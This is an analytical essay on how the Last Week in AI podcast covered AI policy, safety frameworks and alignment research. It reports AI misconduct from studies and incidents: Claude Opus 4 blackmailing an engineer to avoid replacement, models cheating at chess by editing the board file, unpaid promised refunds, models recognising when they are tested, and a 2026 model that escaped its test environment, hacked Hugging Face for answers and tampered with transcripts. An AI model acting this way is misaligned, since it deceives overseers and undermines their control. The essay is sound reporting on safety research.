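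Gladstone wanted Congress to ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power, and to create a federal agency to set the limit. Developers below the limit but near the frontier would need the government's permission to train and release new models. The firm also asked the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), possibly with prison sentences. It recommended tighter controls on AI chips and more money for alignment research.

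This went far beyond anything Washington was considering. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told *Time* that the government was very unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs. Supporters of open models objected to the proposal on weights because outside researchers and small companies depend on models they can download. A limit on computing power would also be hard to maintain, given what Harris said in #170. If better algorithms can cut the cost of a training run by nine-tenths, the limit would soon miss the models it was meant to cover, and the agency would have to keep lowering it. Each cut would bring in more developers, including many with no interest in building AGI.

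Harris missed #159, the episode with Daniel and the first after the report's release. He was on the next, Last Week in AI's *#160* (2024), and the show was open about his connection to the report, including "Jeremie's Action Plan" in the episode title. The report got five and a half minutes of a Policy & Safety segment that ran more than 23, slightly less than a benchmark for dangerous knowledge in AI models. The show covered it under *Time*'s headline about an "extinction-level" threat. Harris had also named Gladstone as his company when he introduced himself in Last Week in AI's *#154*, before the report came out.

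Harris was right to make the disclosure, and five and a half minutes was restrained for a host promoting a report on extinction risk. But listeners still needed an opposing view, and Kurenkov, the only other person in the conversation, says he tends to let Harris do the talking on policy. A guest who disliked the plan would have served listeners better, even for ten minutes.

The same problem affects Harris's inside information more generally, though some of it was valuable. In #170 he said that many people at OpenAI privately thought the data centres then being planned, for training runs in 2027 and 2028, would be the ones to produce AGI, but that they could be wrong. Their belief helps explain why the company was talking to Gulf investors about enormous sums, and few other news podcasts had a host who could have reported this.

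But Harris usually refused to say which labs he meant, how many people had told him something, or what the firm had asked them. This was reasonable, since he had promised to protect his sources, but it meant listeners could not tell whether a problem existed at one company or at all of them. When he said, during a story about OpenAI, that the accusations matched what he had heard about labs in general, most listeners would have taken him to mean OpenAI. Some of his claims had outside support. The letter's signatories described a similar culture under their own names, and in July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and stolen details of its technology. OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government, so the theft supports Harris's claims about weak security more than his claims about spies.

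### California's bill

A milder attempt to regulate the most powerful models, SB 1047, reached California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that September. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and answer in court for catastrophic harm. It didn't require a licence or cap computing power. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out large models even when they weren't used for anything risky. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, who discussed what he had learned from the defeat in an interview listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*.

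The veto was in the title of episode #185, in October 2024, but Harris wasn't on the show. Last Week in AI credited Kurenkov and Purcell for that episode, and Kurenkov and Krohn for the next. Harris, who had asked the State Department for much stricter measures, returned for #187 at the end of the month.

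## Safety frameworks and alignment research on the show

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the biggest labs had already published their own safety plans, called *frontier safety frameworks*. In these, a developer describes dangerous capabilities in advance, tests each new model for them, and promises extra safeguards for any model that has them. In most cases, no outsider has to agree that the tests were good enough.

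### How a threshold works

Anthropic's framework has numbered AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model crosses one of the framework's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic must then apply its Level 3 protections.

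Some of Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 limit what customers can get out of the model, and the rest guard against theft. In May 2025, Anthropic ran filters over users' requests and the model's answers. It trained the filters on artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and offered rewards to people who found a way through. Filters can't protect a model once someone has stolen its weights, so Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave its systems. The weights are an enormous file, and a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. Last Week in AI highlighted the rewards, the artificial jailbreaks and the data limits in its notes to episode #210.

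Anthropic applied Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was over the threshold, though it hadn't shown that the model was. This was the cautious choice, but a less cautious company could have interpreted the same results differently.

Kurenkov and Harris covered the story last in episode #210, more than an hour and a half into the show. They had spent seven minutes earlier on what the new Claude models could do.

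### Whether the promises bind anyone

The first such promises came in July 2023, when seven companies told the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights. The hosts discussed this for five minutes in episode 131. According to Last Week in AI, they also spent about five minutes each in the same segment on an Anthropic post about the security of frontier models and a story about "the $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity". A week later, they spent five and a half minutes on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up.

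Anthropic first published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. It's unclear how much time the show gave those three documents. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft framework in early 2025, and the hosts discussed it for over five minutes in episode #200.

The hosts also spent six minutes of episode #208 on OpenAI's rewrite of its safety framework. The new version concentrated on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, and no longer treated persuasion as one of the main dangers. It also let OpenAI loosen its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections. That makes some commercial sense, but it means the safeguards could weaken when competition is fiercest. In the previous episode, the hosts had spent three and a half minutes on a report that OpenAI was cutting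 the time allowed for safety tests.

There are no transcripts of these discussions, so the best evidence of what Harris thought comes from elsewhere. In episode #170, he discussed a promising safety technique and said someone now had to make sure "all the labs that ought to use these things" did so, which he called a policy problem. He had also asked the State Department for licensing and legal limits on training. He plainly didn't think voluntary policies were enough. Kurenkov's view is harder to establish.

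By 2026, some of this was becoming law. The narrower bill that Newsom signed requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The hosts spent three minutes of #230 on a New York safety law, which Last Week in AI described as the second major one in the US. In #248, in June 2026, they spent six minutes on a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with outside testing of models.

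### From "high" to "critical"

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model rated "high" could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A "critical" model could do this to many of the best-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is "critical".

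Harris had expected this in #170, in June 2024, when he and Kurenkov discussed a paper in which a team of AI agents, built on GPT-4, attacked software with flaws that nobody had described to them. One agent planned the attack and others specialised in particular methods. Given five attempts at each of 15 real flaws, the team succeeded 53% of the time. Harris said "the debate is sort of over" about whether language models could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and expected one to be possible within a couple of years. Results on 15 flaws are weak evidence that a catastrophic attack was possible, but he was right that the capability was growing quickly. Kurenkov drew a milder conclusion, that "you don't have to believe in AI doom or X risk" to worry about this.

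In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, became the first OpenAI model to get the "high" rating for hacking. The hosts discussed it in Last Week in AI's *#235* (2026), which some directories number #234. The transcript doesn't label speakers, but the hosts can be told apart because they often use each other's names. Harris thought the rating made sense but worried more about the tests behind such ratings, which he described as "no longer actually tracking reality". Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had been unable to draw firm conclusions about Anthropic's latest Claude because the model seemed to know when it was being tested, and a threshold doesn't protect anyone if a model can behave differently during tests.

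The hosts disagreed more openly about self-improvement, another of the dangers in OpenAI's framework. The company said its staff had used early versions of Codex to find bugs in the model's own training and manage its release. Kurenkov called the talk of recursive self-improvement "a nothing burger", because Codex had sped up the researchers' work without making the model any smarter. Harris had just said the opposite, though he agreed the evidence was "so fuzzy". He worried that people would keep dismissing each step until the last one was complete.

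They had a similar exchange about METR, a group that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can finish. Harris thought this length was doubling about every four months rather than every seven, though he was going by only about ten data points. Kurenkov pointed out that the latest estimate, six and a half hours, could be anywhere from three to 17, but he still thought the trend was real.

The "high" rating soon stopped being unusual. In March, Last Week in AI mentioned safety measures for "high cyber capability" in its notes on GPT-5.4. By #244 in May, the rating also applied to GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model that most people use in ChatGPT (Last Week in AI, 2026). Three months earlier, it had applied to a specialist coding tool. In September, #256 covered Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical", and reported that Anthropic's new Fable 5.1 had made big gains in biology but was still below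 the company's risk threshold. The two companies set different thresholds, so this doesn't mean that Fable was the safer model.

### What the system cards got

A *system card* is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Outsiders usually learn from it how the model did against the framework.

The best-known system card of 2025 was Claude 4's. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model usually tried to blackmail the engineer. The scenario was artificial and designed to leave the model few other options. In episode #211, the hosts spent only a minute on the news story about the blackmail and four and a half minutes on Claude's willingness to report users to the authorities. They ended the episode with an article called "The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read".

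System cards came up regularly after that. The hosts spent five minutes on GPT-5.2's in #229, mostly on biology and hacking, judging by the summary. For Claude Opus 4.7, in #241, the show listed the risk of deception, a training bug, and attempts to adjust the model's awareness of being tested. In #248, the hosts spent 22 minutes on the launch of Claude Fable 5, far longer than on anything else that week. According to its system card, the model recognised tests and sometimes overstepped its instructions. Users were angrier about hidden guardrails, for which Anthropic apologised. All of this coverage was in the Tools & Apps section.

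### Circuit breakers

The hosts' fullest discussion of alignment research in #170 began with interpretability. OpenAI had found 16 million "features" inside GPT-4, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as human imperfection. Kurenkov thought such work was beginning to challenge the common claim that nobody knows what goes on inside these models, and reminded Harris of having made a similar claim on Joe Rogan's podcast. Harris replied that he hadn't meant it so absolutely. He welcomed the research but wasn't sure it would keep up as models grew.

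They were both more excited by the next paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*, by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who later changed the title to "Circuit Breakers". Most safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model can still answer them, so a clever prompt may get the answer out. Zou and colleagues instead tried to disrupt the internal activity that produces the answer.

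They trained the model on two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary, and compared its internal activity with that of an untouched copy. Training pushed the two models' activity apart on harmful text until it pointed in unrelated directions, and penalised any difference on ordinary text. The trained model lapses into nonsense when it starts to produce something dangerous, and otherwise works much as before. Across a range of attacks, harmful answers fell by about 90% for one small model and 87% for another, while scores on general tests barely changed.

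Kurenkov introduced the technique as a way of interfering with a model while it runs. Harris corrected him, explaining that the change happens in training, and described the two collections clearly. He said that training sends the harmful activity to random values, which is an acceptable simplification for a podcast, although the main method only makes the activity point away from its original direction. He overstated the effect when he said the technique removes the model's underlying ability to do harm. Within weeks, other researchers got harmful answers from the protected models with stronger attacks that required access to the weights, which showed that the models still had the knowledge.

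Harris said the paper offered "not just diagnosis, but also treatment" for extreme risks, but thought that with superintelligence "all bets are off". Kurenkov didn't raise that doubt, and called the paper's method the next logical step after teaching models to refuse requests. People soon got round the method, so Harris could have been doubtful about present-day models too.

### Bad code and rigged chess

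The Policy & Safety section of #201, the March 2025 episode in which Zhou replaced Harris, covered only alignment research. Harris had also missed #197 in January, when the hosts of the podcast *Latent Space* filled in. He seems to have missed #213 that summer too. The episode notes list him, but the transcript has a guest called Bashir, so a credit doesn't prove that Harris took part in an episode.

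One of the two papers in #201 was *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the problem. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave dangerous advice to people who asked about unrelated things. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the model must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

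This matters because companies routinely retrain models for narrow jobs. But the 20% figure comes from questions chosen to bring the behaviour out, and the rate on a broader set was much lower. The show's notes correctly describe the finding as narrow training that causes broad misalignment, but they don't give Kurenkov's or Zhou's opinion of it. Harris was back that December for #228, which covered a follow-up study. The researchers taught a model old-fashioned names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the 19th century.

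The other paper was about *specification gaming*, which means following an instruction literally while defeating its purpose. Palisade Research, a non-profit, told AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program that no language model could beat fairly. The models could also run commands on the computer, and some edited the file that stored the position of the pieces to give themselves a winning board. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. Older models generally tried to cheat only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The instructions didn't forbid cheating, so the study is better evidence that these models take a goal too literally than that they mean harm.

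Kurenkov and Zhou spent three and a half minutes on it. The show returned to the subject in episode #235, which covered a test where Claude ran a simulated vending-machine business and was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Claude made over $8,000 on average, and saved money by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay.

### The hot mess

Later in #235, the hosts covered *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Anthropic researchers asked what kind of mistakes models make as tasks get harder. If a model answers the same question 100 times and gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is *bias*, as you would expect from a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal. If the wrong answers vary widely, the error is *variance*. The researchers defined *incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

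Models became less coherent the longer they reasoned. Bigger models were more coherent on easy tasks but often no better, and sometimes worse, on hard ones. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine carrying out a plan.

Kurenkov described this kind of misalignment as "an inability to do what it is supposed to". He suggested that stronger models have the problem more, which is true in only some of the experiments, and Harris added the distinction between easy and hard tasks. Harris also explained that the paper was an argument against the paperclip maximiser, an example he had used in 2022 to explain his fears. He presented the argument fairly and did not try to rebut it. Kurenkov then correctly reported the practical advice, which was to worry more about badly chosen goals and about models that cheat to earn rewards.

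The hosts didn't mention an important limit of the measure. A model that acted on a secret plan in one run out of ten would also count as incoherent, because its behaviour would vary. A model can also make few errors even when variance accounts for a large share of them, so a more "incoherent" model may still be more reliable.

### The summer of 2026

Five months later, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. The incident resembled the chess study much more than an industrial accident. It later emerged that thousands of agents had taken part and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and that the transcripts had been tampered with. This is hard to explain as incoherence, though *Hot Mess* had warned about exactly this kind of cheating.

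Going by the times in Last Week in AI, the hosts spent just over an hour on the incident across #253 to #256, more than twice as long as they spent on Altman's firing and return. The longest discussion, in #254, lasted 29 minutes. They then spent seven minutes on Anthropic's discovery that its own systems had broken into computers at three organisations, followed by shorter items on a Meta model, a Chinese model and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* covered the same cases and linked to Anthropic's investigation and Hugging Face's technical account.

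The show also covered responses to AI risk. In #253, the hosts spent seven minutes on a bill in Congress for an AI "kill switch" and five minutes on a letter in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic asked the government to help pace AI progress. In #254, they spent three minutes on a White House plan for voluntary security reviews before release. In #255, they spent five and a half minutes on OpenAI's decision to pause a major training run for two weeks while it tightened security. The episode notes include the question of whether safety was becoming a bottleneck.

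Astra came out too late for #256, but the Last Week in AI newsletter covered it in issue #343, leading with the model's skill at using a computer. OpenAI was releasing it in stages, starting with a limited group of business customers, and hadn't said whether free users would get it.
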